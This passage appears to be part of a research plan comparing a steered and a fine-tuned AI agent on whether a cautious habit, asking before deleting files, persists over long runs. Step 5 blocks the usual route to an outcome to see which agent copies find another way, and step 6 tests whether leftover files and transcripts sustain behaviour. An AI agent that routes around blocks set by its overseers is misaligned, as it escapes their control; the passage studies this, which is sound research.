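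4. Run both, along with a prompted copy and an untouched one, many times from identical files. Record task success, the step of the first lapse and what happens after it.
5. Block the usual route to the outcome in some runs and see which copies find another.
6. Halfway through other runs, switch off the vector in the steered agent and put the original weights back into the fine-tuned one. Continue half of these with the altered files and transcript, and half with both restored.

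If the fine-tuned agent still asks before deleting files at step 80 and the steered one has stopped, training produced the more durable disposition, even though the two behaved the same on a single request. The last step of the test separates this difference from the effect of the agents' surroundings. If both agents keep asking after the switch, but only where the old files and transcript remain, those records are sustaining the behaviour without the need for the vector or the new weights.
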